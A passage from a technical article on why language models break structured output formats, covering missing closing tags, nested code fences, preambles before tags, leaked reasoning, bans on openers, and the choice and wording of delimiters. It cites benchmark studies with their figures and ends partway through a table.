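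They changed the server to report malformed output as an error, which prompts the harness to sample the turn again. The second sample was usually well formed, and the score rose to 64.64 percent. The model made the original mistake, but the software hid it, and a developer who saw only the parsed tool calls would have blamed the model's choice of tools. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes a harness that avoids the conversion by reading and writing the model's own tokens, though it still retries malformed calls up to ten times.

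### Ending the turn instead of closing the tag

If the first three checks find nothing, the model ended its own turn while the tag was still open. After `August 15th`, the model sometimes generates the end-of-turn token instead of the first piece of `</deadline>`, plausibly because the answer is complete and replies in ordinary chats tend to end there.

Assume for illustration that closing has a probability of 0.97, stopping has a probability of 0.03, and nothing else has any chance. With two candidates, the softmax formula depends only on the gap between their logits, $d = z_{\text{close}} - z_{\text{stop}}$:

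$$p(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{d}}$$

A stopping probability of 0.03 corresponds to a gap of about 3.48. If a change in the prompt lowered the stop score by 2, the gap would grow to 5.48 and the stopping probability would fall to about 0.4 percent. Raising the stop score by 2 instead would increase the probability to about 19 percent.

Sampling settings also affect how often the model stops here. Halving the temperature doubles the gap and cuts the chance of stopping from 3 percent to about 0.1 percent. Greedy decoding would never stop here. Top-p sampling at 0.95 wouldn't either, because the closing tag alone has at least 95 percent of the probability, so all other tokens are excluded.

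A developer can check whether random sampling caused the missing tag by running the same prompt at a temperature of zero. If the tag is still missing, ending the turn was the model's most probable continuation, and lowering the temperature won't fix the problem. The developer then has to change the prompt, the model or the method of enforcing the format.

Small failure rates compound when a job needs many tags. If each block in a 20-block job has a 99.5 percent chance of closing, all 20 close in about 90 percent of jobs, because $0.995^{20} \approx 0.905$. At 97 percent per block, all 20 close in 54 percent of jobs. For all 20 to close in 99 percent of jobs, each block would need about a 99.95 percent chance of closing.

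This calculation assumes the blocks are independent, which is a better assumption for 20 separate replies than for one reply with 20 blocks. A single reply has a natural place to end only after its last block, so early stopping is mainly a risk for the last closing tag. Nesting errors can happen at any block.

### How models learn when to stop

The early-stop account assumes that models learn where to stop from where their training texts ended. Several training studies support that assumption, though none tests whether models omit a requested tag.

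In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) investigated a model that seemed to have become worse at reasoning. After training on more text, its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had dropped from about 47 to 25.14. Many replies contained the correct answer, but the model kept writing after it.

The cause was in the training loss, the penalty a model receives for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The training program had masked this penalty wherever the next token was the end token, so the model wasn't trained to end a text. When Li and colleagues restored the penalty and left the training data unchanged, the score rose to 66.44. Failing to stop is the opposite fault to a missing closing tag, but the result shows that a model can produce a correct answer without stopping in the right place.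 A model whose training replies nearly always ended right after the answer might similarly stop there even when a tag is due, though the experiment doesn't test this inference.

A closing marker can lead a model to stop writing. Cheng and colleagues found that base models frequently returned nothing when a coding prompt ended with a closing code fence. They suggest that the models treated the fence as the end of a document, and they removed it from the prompts to get the models to write code. They don't say how often the empty replies occurred, and instruction-tuned models may behave differently. Still, the finding suggests a risk with nested tags. Once a model has written `</deadline>`, the text looks more finished, so the model may stop before writing `</email>`.

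*The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) reviews some of the research on the end token from before chat models became common. In 2020, Newman and colleagues trained models on strings of balanced brackets. Those trained without an end token could handle strings up to ten times longer than the ones in training. Their explanation was that training with an end token made the other models keep track of length and stop around the lengths they had seen. In 2021, Kulikov and colleagues reported that translation models gave too much probability to short outputs and therefore stopped too early.

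Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva found a similar bias in models that describe images. These models were trained on short captions and wrote short ones, although the language models inside them could write at length. Further training that only lowered the end token's probability lengthened one model's captions from about 10 words to 29. Blocking the end token during generation, a cruder method, lengthened them to 36 words but reduced coherence from 3.1 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. The model given further training scored 2.9.

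Blocking the end token is a problem for tagged output because the reply still has to end after the tag. The stop score needs to be low just before `</deadline>` and high just after it.

### Losing count of fences

A model can also omit a closing marker because it fails to track which blocks are open. Most of the evidence concerns code fences, which are especially easy to confuse because the same characters open and close a block. After an opening fence of three backticks, the next line containing only three or more backticks closes the block. Only an opening fence can carry a label such as `python`. To show one block inside another, a writer has to make the outer fence longer than the inner one.

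Users have complained about missing closing tags for years. Lee and Kang list sixteen public reports and discussions, including bug reports for tools from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and JetBrains. One post on OpenAI's forum is about a code block missing a line of backticks. Lee and Kang also describe a Python tutorial that looked fine in a chat window, but when the user copied it into a stricter editor, every code block after the first merged with the surrounding prose. These cases show that the fault occurs in ordinary use, but they can't be used to calculate how often, because nobody counts the replies that caused no complaint. When a report omits the raw text and the stop reason, readers often can't tell a model's mistake from a display error.

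In one of Lee and Kang's examples, they sent Claude Opus 4.5 a user's request for a four-slide presentation as a Markdown file. The model wrapped its whole answer in a three-backtick fence and also used three backticks for the C code inside. On line 23, the fence that should have ended the first piece of code closed the wrapper instead. The final fence, on line 95, then opened a new block. A program that extracted the first block got lines 2 to 22, about half of the presentation.

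Lee and Kang measured such errors by combining 180 programming and formatting tasks with prompts that forbade an outer fence, required one or didn't mention it. They also varied the content from a single code example to several examples with their raw Markdown source. They turned reasoning off, set the temperature to zero and discarded replies that hit the token limit, which left 19,128 replies from nine models.

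| Result | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fences | 8,449 | 44.2% |
| Premature closure: an inner fence ends the outer block, and the fences don't balance | 1,735 | 9.1% |
| Unclosed fence: a block is still open at the end | 2,281 | 11.9% |
| Latent collision: the fences balance, but the outer one is too short to contain the inner ones | 6,663 | 34.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the prompts. When the prompt required an outer fence, 95.5 percent of replies failed in one of the three ways, compared with 8.1 percent when the prompt forbade one and the model obeyed. The nine models, the newest from 2025, also differed widely. Llama 3.1-70B left a fence open in 36.5 percent of its replies and GPT-4o in 0.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never left a fence open, but it failed nearly every time the prompt required an outer fence. In about nine in ten of those failures, the fences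 balanced but the outer one was too short, which can still break a strict parser.

### Nesting or early stopping?

The results for Llama 3.1-70B help to separate the two explanations. The table gives the share of its replies with an unclosed fence.

| Content requested | Outer fence forbidden | Outer fence required |
|---|---|---|
| One code example | 0% | 53% |
| One example and its raw Markdown source | 84% | 27% |
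| Examples with raw source in at least two places | 79% | 23% |
| Examples with a table, a quotation and a list | 0% | 14% |

With ordinary code examples and no outer fence, the model closed every block. It therefore had no general tendency to stop before a closing fence. The failures appeared when the prompt called for fences inside other fences. (The lower figures on the right don't mean that the documents improved: with an outer fence, many replies failed through premature closure or latent collision instead.)

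Lee and Kang attribute almost all the unclosed fences to nesting errors rather than to the models stopping early. When they re-examined the unclosed replies, they found that those with no further fence line after the opening one made up less than 0.2 percent of the total, even for the worst model.

That count is weaker evidence than it seems. Every prompt in this part of the test asked for at least one code example, so a wrapped reply would normally contain more fence lines however it ended. If a model opens the outer fence, writes a complete code example with its own two fences, and then ends its turn, the closing outer fence is missing because the model stopped. But the reply contains further fences, so it goes into the group that Lee and Kang attribute to nesting. Some of the 53 percent in the table could be replies of this kind.

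The test's temperature of zero is another limitation. At that setting, a 3 percent chance of stopping never produces a stop. The unclosed fences in this data come from positions where ending the turn was the most probable continuation, so the study can't show how often sampling at ordinary temperatures causes an early stop. Lee and Kang left other temperatures for later work.

The seven newer models tested included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, both of which now have successors. When the prompt required an outer fence, six of the seven still failed in at least 96 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 34.7 percent.

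Real requests produced far fewer failures. Lee and Kang sent the newer models 248 requests for Markdown documents, taken from public chat logs, and got 1,632 usable replies. Of these, 21 had faulty fences: 19 latent collisions, two unclosed fences and no premature closures. The rate of unclosed fences was about 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 0.03 to 0.45 percent. Most of the replies had no outer fence, so this rate applies to everyday documents, not to deeply nested output.

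### From fences to tags

Tags avoid the main weakness of fences, since `<deadline>` and `</deadline>` can't be mistaken for each other. Lee and Kang found that 7.2 percent of replies had correct boundaries when all the fences were backticks. When the prompt asked for backticks outside and tildes (`~`) inside, so that the two could not collide, 22.2 percent did, and with the tildes outside, 35.3 percent did. Collisions explain part of the problem, but most replies still failed without them.

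JSON is a closer comparison because its opening and closing braces also differ. All 16 models always produced JSON that parsed, even at five or more levels of nesting. Amit Verma's 3,997 JSON attempts likewise had almost no parse errors. Python's triple quotation marks, which open and close a text with the same characters, caused frequent failures. When the prompt asked for a function whose description mentioned the triple quotation mark, none of GPT-4o's or Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies parsed.

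This makes premature closure unlikely for tags unless the payload contains the text `</deadline>`, for instance because the email discusses a web page's code. A parser will then end the payload there, just as it ends a block at an inner fence. A tag name that is unlikely to occur in the source text avoids this.

The JSON results don't show that tags are equally safe. The test covered only 45 documents per model, and by the $3/n$ rule of thumb, 45 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 percent. Models have also seen vast amounts of JSON in training, but may never have seen a newly invented tag. Lee and Kang didn't test tags, and they name HTML as a subject for future work. The part of their finding most likely to apply to tags is the difficulty of keeping track of several open markers, which a flat list of tags mostly avoids.

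### Too many closing brackets

A model that loses track of nesting can also close too much. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier test of Python code written by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two further-trained versions of it. In the first run, all three produced invalid Python in about 0.4 percent of answers. In the second, the original model's rate stayed at 0.40 percent, but the trained versions' rates rose to 63 and 67 percent.

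Most of the errors were surplus or mismatched closing brackets. For the version with the higher rate, these made up 35,562 of 36,051 invalid answers, or 98.6 percent. A typical line was `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`, which has one closing bracket too many. Only one of the 36,051 looked cut off, with a bracket still open near the length limit.

Fetanat couldn't find the cause. The records of the original model files and server settings were incomplete, and a fault in loading the trained versions remains possible. This was a single incident, so it gives no general rate for bracket errors, but it suggests adding a flag for surplus closing markers to the log.

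The study also tested using another language model to judge the output. A larger Qwen model accepted 60.56 percent of the invalid answers from the version with the higher error rate. A parser rejects all of them using very little compute.

### Reading the text that remains

Where the tag is missing often shows which explanation applies. The examples below are invented and assume that the first three checks found nothing.

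| Reply | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| `<deadline>August 15th` | An early stop, since there is no nesting to lose track of |
| `<email><deadline>August 15th</email>` | A nesting error, since the model went on writing after the missing tag |
| `<deadline>August 15th</deadline></deadline>` | A nesting error in the other direction |
| `<deadline>August 15th</date>` | A wrong name, since the model did try to close the tag |
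| `<email><deadline>August 15th</deadline>` | Either an early stop or a nesting error |

The last reply is the hardest to diagnose because the model may have ended its turn either because the content was complete or because closing the inner tag made the whole reply look closed. A developer can test this by requesting the same information without the inner tag many times, using the same settings. If `<email>` goes unclosed just as often, the nesting isn't the cause. If the fault disappears, the simplest fix is to keep the flat format.

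An open-weight model allows a more direct test. The developer supplies the prompt and the reply up to the point where the closing tag is due, runs the model for one step, and compares the probability of the end-of-turn token with that of the tag's first token. Repeating this for a few hundred prompts, with and without an inner tag, would show how close the two probabilities are and whether nesting changes the gap.

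The 0.97 and 0.03 in the calculation above are placeholders, which a developer can replace with values measured for a particular model and prompt. Lee and Kang scored finished documents, so their data can't supply these probabilities. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* measured the end token's probability, but at the end of chest X-ray reports, where no closing tag was required.

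## Diagnosing text before the opening tag

A log that records only "preamble: yes" does not distinguish between four faults: a conversational opener, reasoning in the visible reply, a code fence, and a refusal or question in place of an answer. Whether they break anything depends on the parser. The table below uses invented replies to the deadline request and compares two programs. One searches the whole reply for a pair of tags. The other requests the same answer as bare JSON and passes the whole reply to a standard JSON parser.

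| Case | Start of the reply | Tag extractor | Bare JSON parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational opener | `Sure! Here is the deadline:` | Works | Fails |
| Visible reasoning | `The email mentions two dates. The first` | Works, unless the reasoning contains draft tags | Fails |
| Code fence | Three backticks | Works | Fails |
| Refusal or question | `Which of the two dates do you mean?` | Finds no payload | Fails |

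### Openers and fences

A preamble that names the tag can make an extractor return the wrong text, as in `I'll use <deadline> tags: <deadline>August 15th</deadline>`. A program that copies everything from the first opening tag to the first closing tag gets ` tags: <deadline>August 15th`. The pattern `<deadline>([^<]+)</deadline>` skips the first opening tag and matches from the second, because it doesn't allow `<` between the opening and closing tags.

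For bare JSON, Verma found 681 fences and nine prose preambles among 1,126 failures. He counted prose as a preamble only if JSON followed it, so a plain-text refusal or question would have counted as a parse error. He recorded one parse error, so his data contain at most one such reply.

Some models omit the code fence when the prompt forbids it. In Galeone and colleagues' test, Gemma 2-9B fenced every reply when the prompt asked for a JSON object but didn't mention fences. An automatic prompt optimizer then added rules requiring a raw JSON object with no Markdown or code blocks, and accuracy on the validation questions rose from 0 to about 80 percent.

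### Reasoning in the visible reply

Visible reasoning can be much longer than an opener. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave ten models 423 tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. The models had to fill gaps in a file and return the missing pieces as a JSON array. All ten ran with hidden reasoning off. The prompt didn't forbid other text, and the parser looked for a JSON code block.

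| Model | Share of output that was prose | Replies with several code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.7% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The extra code blocks were a bigger problem than the prose. A model would write a draft in one block, find a fault in it and write a corrected version in another, but the program read only the first block. One reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained 13 blocks.

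A tag extractor has the same weakness if the reasoning includes draft tags. Reading the last complete pair usually solves this. But if the token limit cuts off the reply during a second draft, the last complete pair holds the draft that the model was replacing. The program should therefore check the stop reason first.

Yao left Claude Opus 4.7 out of the comparison because, on almost every call, the visible reply included a reasoning tag followed by the model's raw reasoning. One reply had about 960 lines before the closing reasoning tag.

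Software that strips reasoning from a reply can't always rely on finding both tags. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes models whose opening reasoning tag is already in the prompt, so the reply contains only the closing one. A program that deletes matched pairs would leave all the reasoning in place, so for these models it has to delete everything up to the closing tag.

Leaked reasoning does the most damage where a parser relies on position. The coding tool Aider reads a file name from one line and the file's contents from the code block that follows. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 began a reply with "Let's start with App.js:", a stray closing reasoning tag and then the file name `App.js`, all on one line. Aider took the whole line as the name and saved the code under that name. The app couldn't be built because its main file was missing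 from its proper place.

Yao and Verma both tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, with very different results. Verma's prompt asked for JSON only, and nine of the model's 502 attempts (1.8 percent) had a preamble. Yao's prompt didn't rule out other text, and more than half of the model's output was prose. Verma's stricter wording may explain part of this gap, but the tasks also differed, since a proof takes far more working out than a list of facts.

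That difference is also a reason not to treat visible reasoning as clutter. When hidden reasoning is off, the model can work through a problem only in its visible reply, and Yao notes that the models that reasoned there may have gained an advantage. Banning all text before the tag could therefore lower accuracy on hard tasks, but banning only openers like "Sure!" would not remove any reasoning.

### Refusals and questions

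A refusal or a clarifying question contains no payload, so no parser can recover one. Some refusals have their own stop reason, but a clarifying question normally has the same stop reason as any other reply. The log therefore needs a flag for replies with no opening tag.

When the text before the opening tag is a question, repeating the format rule is a poor fix. If John Smith's email gives two dates and the model outputs a question about which one counts, a stricter prompt may make it return one of them in the correct format, even though that date could be wrong. Allowing a value such as "unclear" lets the model report the ambiguity in a form the program can read.

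### Why the first tokens matter

A common explanation for conversational openers has three steps:

1. Instruction tuning makes conversational openings likely.
2. The model chooses its first visible token before any of the payload exists.
3. Later tokens continue what the first ones began.

Researchers have measured part of the effect of instruction tuning. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base models with their tuned versions using the *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. At a single position it is

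$$B = \exp\Big(-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)\Big)$$

Two equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 2, while two tokens with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 give about 1.14. Tuning cut the branching factor over a whole reply to between a half and a fifth of its former value. The drop was sometimes much larger at the beginning of replies, for instance from 12 to 1.2.

Tuned models therefore have far fewer ways to start a reply. But the branching factor doesn't show which start they favour. It is 1.14 whether `<` has a probability of 0.97 and `Here` has 0.03, or the other way round. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that tuning steers models toward stylistic words such as "Sure".

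In one experiment, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote replies, and a small tuned model supplied a single word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the branching factor fell. This suggests that a few words in a tuned model's style can narrow what a base model writes next. The experiment doesn't show that a tuned model would put such words before a tag.

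The second step follows from the design of autoregressive models. If a reply starts with `Sure`, the model chose that word when it had the request but none of the answer in front of it. (Hidden reasoning changes this, because the answer may already appear there.)

Multiple-choice questions show how often a first token belongs to the answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked whether a model's most probable first token was one of the answer letters:

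| Model | MMLU (academic subjects) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 95.7% |

Llama's result on SciQ had more to do with how it began its replies than with its ability to pick the right answer. When Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, the right letter ranked first in 97.1 percent of questions, but some other token was even more likely to start the reply. Supplying the start of the reply (prefill) raised the share of valid first tokens to 100 percent. These are small models from 2024, and the large gap between Llama and Qwen is a reason not to assume that every tuned model tends to open with prose.

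The evidence for the third step is more indirect. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a reply gets longer, which means the earlier text increasingly limits what can come next. When they replaced the start of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. This happened in both base and tuned models.

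`Here` presumably leads to "is the deadline:" for the same reason. This continuation delays the tag but doesn't necessarily prevent it, since a tag can naturally follow a colon.

None of these experiments compared the probabilities of `Here` and `<` as the first output token in a request for tagged output. A developer with an open-weight model can make this comparison by running the one-step test for closing tags on the prompt alone.

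### The pull of trained habits

If openers come from training, an instruction against them has to overcome a habit. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow instructions that go against such habits, using 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The questions call for things that training replies rarely contain, such as deliberate spelling mistakes, code without comments, or ten pieces of fitness advice with no list and no paragraph breaks. Through working with the people who write training replies, Zhang and colleagues noticed that these replies nearly always follow a tidy standard format. They call a model's difficulty in departing from that format "cognitive inertia".

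Most models struggled with unusual formatting. On English questions that required it, GPT-5 scored 72.73 out of 100, Claude 4 Opus 47.47, and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-235B only 21.72. In one example, Claude 4 Opus had to plan a week-long trip without a list or separate sections, and it wrote several paragraphs.

Models that followed ordinary instructions well did not always do well on *Inverse IFEval*. The same Qwen model ranked last on it but fifth among 15 models on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of checkable instructions.

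It is uncertain how far this applies to preambles. One sample coding question forbids any text outside the code block, which is close to asking for tags alone. But it also forbids comments and restricts variable names, and the benchmark doesn't score preambles separately. The link to training is also an interpretation, since Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain a model on different replies to see whether the habit changed.

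Even so, most of the models could produce a compliant reply but didn't do so reliably. When the researchers drew 32 replies to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored around 90 or higher. These results favour checking replies and retrying when a program can check the format.

### Does hidden reasoning reduce preambles?

Hidden reasoning might reduce preambles by giving the model somewhere else to work through the problem and by letting it go over the format rule before the visible reply starts. Yao's figures fit the first explanation, because several models reasoned in the visible reply when hidden reasoning was switched off. However, he didn't run the same text-only test with reasoning on. His later experiments used reasoning, but the models submitted their code through a tool, so the two sets of replies can't be compared.

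*Inverse IFEval* offers some support. On the English formatting questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 57.91 and the version without reasoning scored 21.72, though the two versions may also differ in other ways. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a single model tested in both modes, also had the best overall score with reasoning on and the worst English score with it off.

For code without comments, the category that bans outside text, the Qwen version without reasoning did better in English (85.37 against 79.67) but worse in Chinese (70.73 against 82.93).

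Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) examined by hand all 541 prompts of Zhou and colleagues' benchmark and more than 1,000 from another, and found that reasoning helped with a constraint in some cases and hurt in others. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that reasoning almost eliminates the loss of accuracy that comes with structured formats. That result concerns accuracy, and a correct answer can still follow an unwanted preamble such as "Here is the JSON".

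A developer could run the missing experiment by giving one model the same prompts with hidden reasoning on and off, then comparing how often text appears before the opening tag, counting only the visible replies. The token limit would need to be high enough that long reasoning doesn't cut off the replies.

### Small bans, shorter answers

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Away from Collapse* that forbidding an unwanted opener can remove much of the content from the rest of the reply.

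Most of their work is about other small bans. They wrote 40 prompts, ten each for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions. They added one of eight rules to each prompt, such as a ban on commas, on bullet points or on the word "the". GPT-4o compared each reply with one written without the rule and rated both for comprehensiveness on a scale from 1 to 10.

All seven instruction-tuned models did worse under the rules, with average losses ranging from 17.4 percent for Mistral-7B to 48.1 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. Larger models weren't always less affected. Llama-3.3-70B lost 34.7 percent, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.9 percent.

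Ten human raters, who didn't know which replies had followed a rule, found losses of similar size in the three models they judged. Replies written under a rule also contained fewer facts. In a sample of 192 pairs, they had only 49.8 percent of the factual claims in the unrestricted replies.

Three further experiments looked for the cause:

- **Base models.** Under the same eight rules, the untuned versions of three models changed little and in both directions. Qwen's rating rose by 7 percent, while Llama's fell by 8 percent and Mistral's by 11 percent.
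- **Rewriting.** The tuned models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the". Llama kept 96 percent of its original length this way, compared with 49 percent when it had to obey the rule from the start. Mistral went from 52 to 91 percent and Qwen from 13 to 59 percent.
- **Probes.** A probe is a simple statistical model that tries to predict something from a language model's internal activity. Here it read the activity at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began, and predicted the reply's length. In five tuned models, the best probes explained between 51 and 94 percent of the variation in length. In two base models, they did worse than always guessing the average length.

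Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuned models can write full answers under such rules but plan shorter ones when given the rule and the question together.

The base-model comparison is good evidence that tuning is part of the cause. The other two experiments are weaker. The rewriting prompt included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the single-step prompt lacked, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

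Some of the prompts used with the probes contained a ban and some did not. Replies under a ban were much shorter, so a probe could predict length fairly well just by detecting the ban. This would not have worked in base models, where the bans had little effect.

### The ban on openers

The test of openers was smaller and covered only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The rule listed banned openers, such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!", and included the instruction "Start directly with the first substantive sentence of your answer." Three other rules that companies might use served as comparisons. The table gives the change in comprehensiveness.

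| Added rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| No conversational opener | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedged claims ("may", "might") | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

Banning openers cut Qwen's average reply from 448 words to 113. The judge preferred the unrestricted reply in every pair for Qwen and in 92 percent of pairs for Llama.

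Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that the opener works as a trigger. In training, "Certainly!" tends to come before a long, well-organized answer, so a model that can't write it fails to start that kind of answer. They point out that replies with and without a lexical ban diverge within the first three tokens. Yang and colleagues' experiment with single words, in which a few early words narrowed the rest of the text, also fits this explanation.

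The unrestricted replies printed in the study cast doubt on this explanation because they don't start with a conversational opener. Llama's explanation of gradient descent begins with a bold heading, and Qwen's answer about vaccines begins "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system". If most unrestricted replies look like these, the ban removed nothing the models would have written, and a missing trigger can't explain the loss. The study doesn't report how many unrestricted replies began with an opener.

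The probe results also seem to conflict with this explanation. If the length of a reply is largely settled before its first token, the opener can't be what settles it. The rule about hedging says nothing about how to begin, yet it lowered Llama's results more than the ban on openers did. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran the base-model, rewriting and probe experiments only with rules like the comma ban, so it is unknown whether the ban on openers would give the same results.

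A simpler explanation is that the models took the rule as a request for a short answer. People who tell an assistant to skip the pleasantries and start directly often do want brevity, and Qwen's 113 words would be a sensible response to them. But this can't fully explain the result, because a ban on commas isn't an obvious request for brevity and it shortened Qwen's replies even more. Perhaps these models write less whenever a prompt contains an unusual style rule, and the wording about starting directly adds to the effect.

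Two extra conditions would help separate these explanations. One would keep the ban and add a sentence asking for the same length and detail as usual. If the replies returned to normal, the ban had probably worked as a request for brevity. The other would drop the ban and supply the first substantive sentence of the answer as the start of the reply. If the model still wrote a full answer, it didn't need the opener to trigger one.

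### What a ban could cost in tagged output

The 40 prompts called for several paragraphs of free prose, and none required tags or JSON in the reply. A ban on openers is unlikely to remove content from a payload as short as `August 15th`. The risk is greater when the tags enclose a summary, report or explanation, because a model can drop half the content and still pass every format check. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are also small models from 2024, and the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

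A developer who wants to ban openers from longer payloads should compare payloads with and without the ban side by side. When a judge rated Llama's replies one at a time, the eight lexical bans seemed to lower quality by only 3.5 percent on average, but when it saw both replies together, the loss in comprehensiveness was 23.4 percent. If the program already uses a tag extractor, it may be better not to ban openers, because "Here is the summary:" uses only a few tokens and can be discarded without changing the payload.

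## Wording, repeating and placing the format instruction

Once the developer knows from the log which fault is common, changing the prompt is usually the easiest remedy to try. The developer has to choose a delimiter, word the rule, and decide where to put it, whether to repeat it and whether to show an example. The evidence is better on delimiters and wording than on the other choices, and much of it concerns JSON and small open-weight models.

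### Familiar and unfamiliar delimiters

A model can follow a common format perfectly and still fail at a slightly different one. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on reasoning questions and questions about long documents, with answers required in 21 formats. Some formats were standard, such as JSON, XML (a data format built from tags) and `\boxed{}` (a typesetting command that draws a box around a mathematical answer). Others were altered versions, such as `\boxed[ ]`, which has square brackets instead of curly ones.

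GPT-4.1 had the best formatting score of the 11 models, at 86.9 percent. It used the standard box correctly every time but the altered one only 53 percent of the time. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-235B fell from 100 to 73 percent. The 53 percent is a rough figure because the 1,000 questions include only about 48 per format on average, but the drop is too large to be chance.

Zhang, Bei and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised particular patterns in training rather than learned to follow formatting instructions in general, but they didn't retrain a model to check this. The result is still a good reason to avoid delimiters that nearly match a common one, such as a closing tag with a backslash instead of a slash.

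There is a similar gap between whole formats. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) compared three established data formats with TOON, a compact new format that the eight open-weight models tested hadn't learned in training. The TOON prompts therefore included formatting rules from its official specification. Each model answered 50 requests per format. TOON's results are given as a range because it was tested in a separate run against each of the other three formats.

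| Format | Replies that parsed | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 99.0% | 296 |
| YAML | 98.5% | 276 |
| XML | 98.5% | 473 |
| TOON | 62.2–63.5% | 218–239 |

The gap depended on the model. Gemma 3 4B almost never produced correct TOON, while Llama 3.3 70B did about as well with it as with the other formats. A detailed specification can therefore be enough for a capable model. XML used the most tokens, partly because every closing tag repeats a name, but this adds very few tokens when the output is a single date.

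XML did much worse than JSON in a test on hospital notes. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven small models on extracting information from 105 notes and ran their output through a standard parser. With a prompt to extract anything medically relevant, 39 to 62 percent of the XML replies parsed, depending on the model, compared with 60 to 100 percent of the JSON replies. With prompts limited to medications, symptoms or demographics, the ranges rose to 82–98 percent for XML and 94–100 percent for JSON.

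For some models, the scope of the request mattered more than the format. Narrowing the request raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the XML format from 54 to 97 percent, while keeping the open request and switching to JSON raised compliance only to 60 percent. Phi-4, a larger model, improved about as much with either change.

These failure rates probably overstate the risk for the deadline request. Hospital notes contain many symbols and measurements, and Neveditsin and colleagues list unescaped special characters among the common errors. A standard XML parser rejects a whole document because of one unescaped `&`, but a program that only looks for a pair of tags would accept it.

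The choice of format can also affect how much correct information the program gets. *Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) tested JSON, XML and inline key-value pairs on 13 open-weight models, using seven benchmarks in which the model picks out names in text or details in spoken commands. The format changed the F1 score by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found, so it reflects wrong answers as well as unreadable ones. *Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar and colleagues, 2026) also found shifts of over 40 percent in some cases, and found that no format was consistently best.

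Lepagnol and colleagues recommend choosing the format for each model and task by testing on a small set of examples. None of these comparisons covers a made-up tag name around a short payload, so a developer who wants to use `<deadline>` has to run that test too.

### When a paraphrase changes the rule

In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) wrote 150 queries, made five variants of each by changing words, changing sentence structure or expanding the text, and gave them to five compact models from 2025. Some of the queries were closed-form, asking for a bare label or a single choice. Only about 22 percent of the replies to variants of these queries contained the correct label. The other 78 percent or so were outside the permitted answers, often in conversational prose, even at a temperature of zero.

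The meaning of the 78 percent depends on whether the variants still asked for a bare label. For example, a rewrite of the invented prompt "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word." could keep the question but drop the second sentence. The result is strong evidence that harmless rewording breaks formats if the variants kept the format instruction, but not if the models were answering questions that no longer specified a format. Liu and Meng call the variants "content-preserving" and ask whether models still use the format of "the original task", which fits either reading. Until that is settled, the 78 percent can't be used to estimate how often rewording a format rule leads models to break it.

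The two shares add up to about 100 percent, which leaves no separate share for replies with a permitted but wrong label, such as "positive" for a negative review. The 78 percent may include some of these replies.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight small open-weight models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return a JSON object with three fields: the category, a supporting quotation, and three short phrases from the text called `trigger_terms`. They wrote the prompt in four ways and ran each version three times. They printed all their prompts, so readers can check what each paraphrase kept.

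The table shows, for four of the models, how often a program could extract valid JSON, even if other text surrounded it. The second column shows whether the prompt described `trigger_terms` as a list, which JSON puts in square brackets.

| Wording of the overall format | "List"? | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
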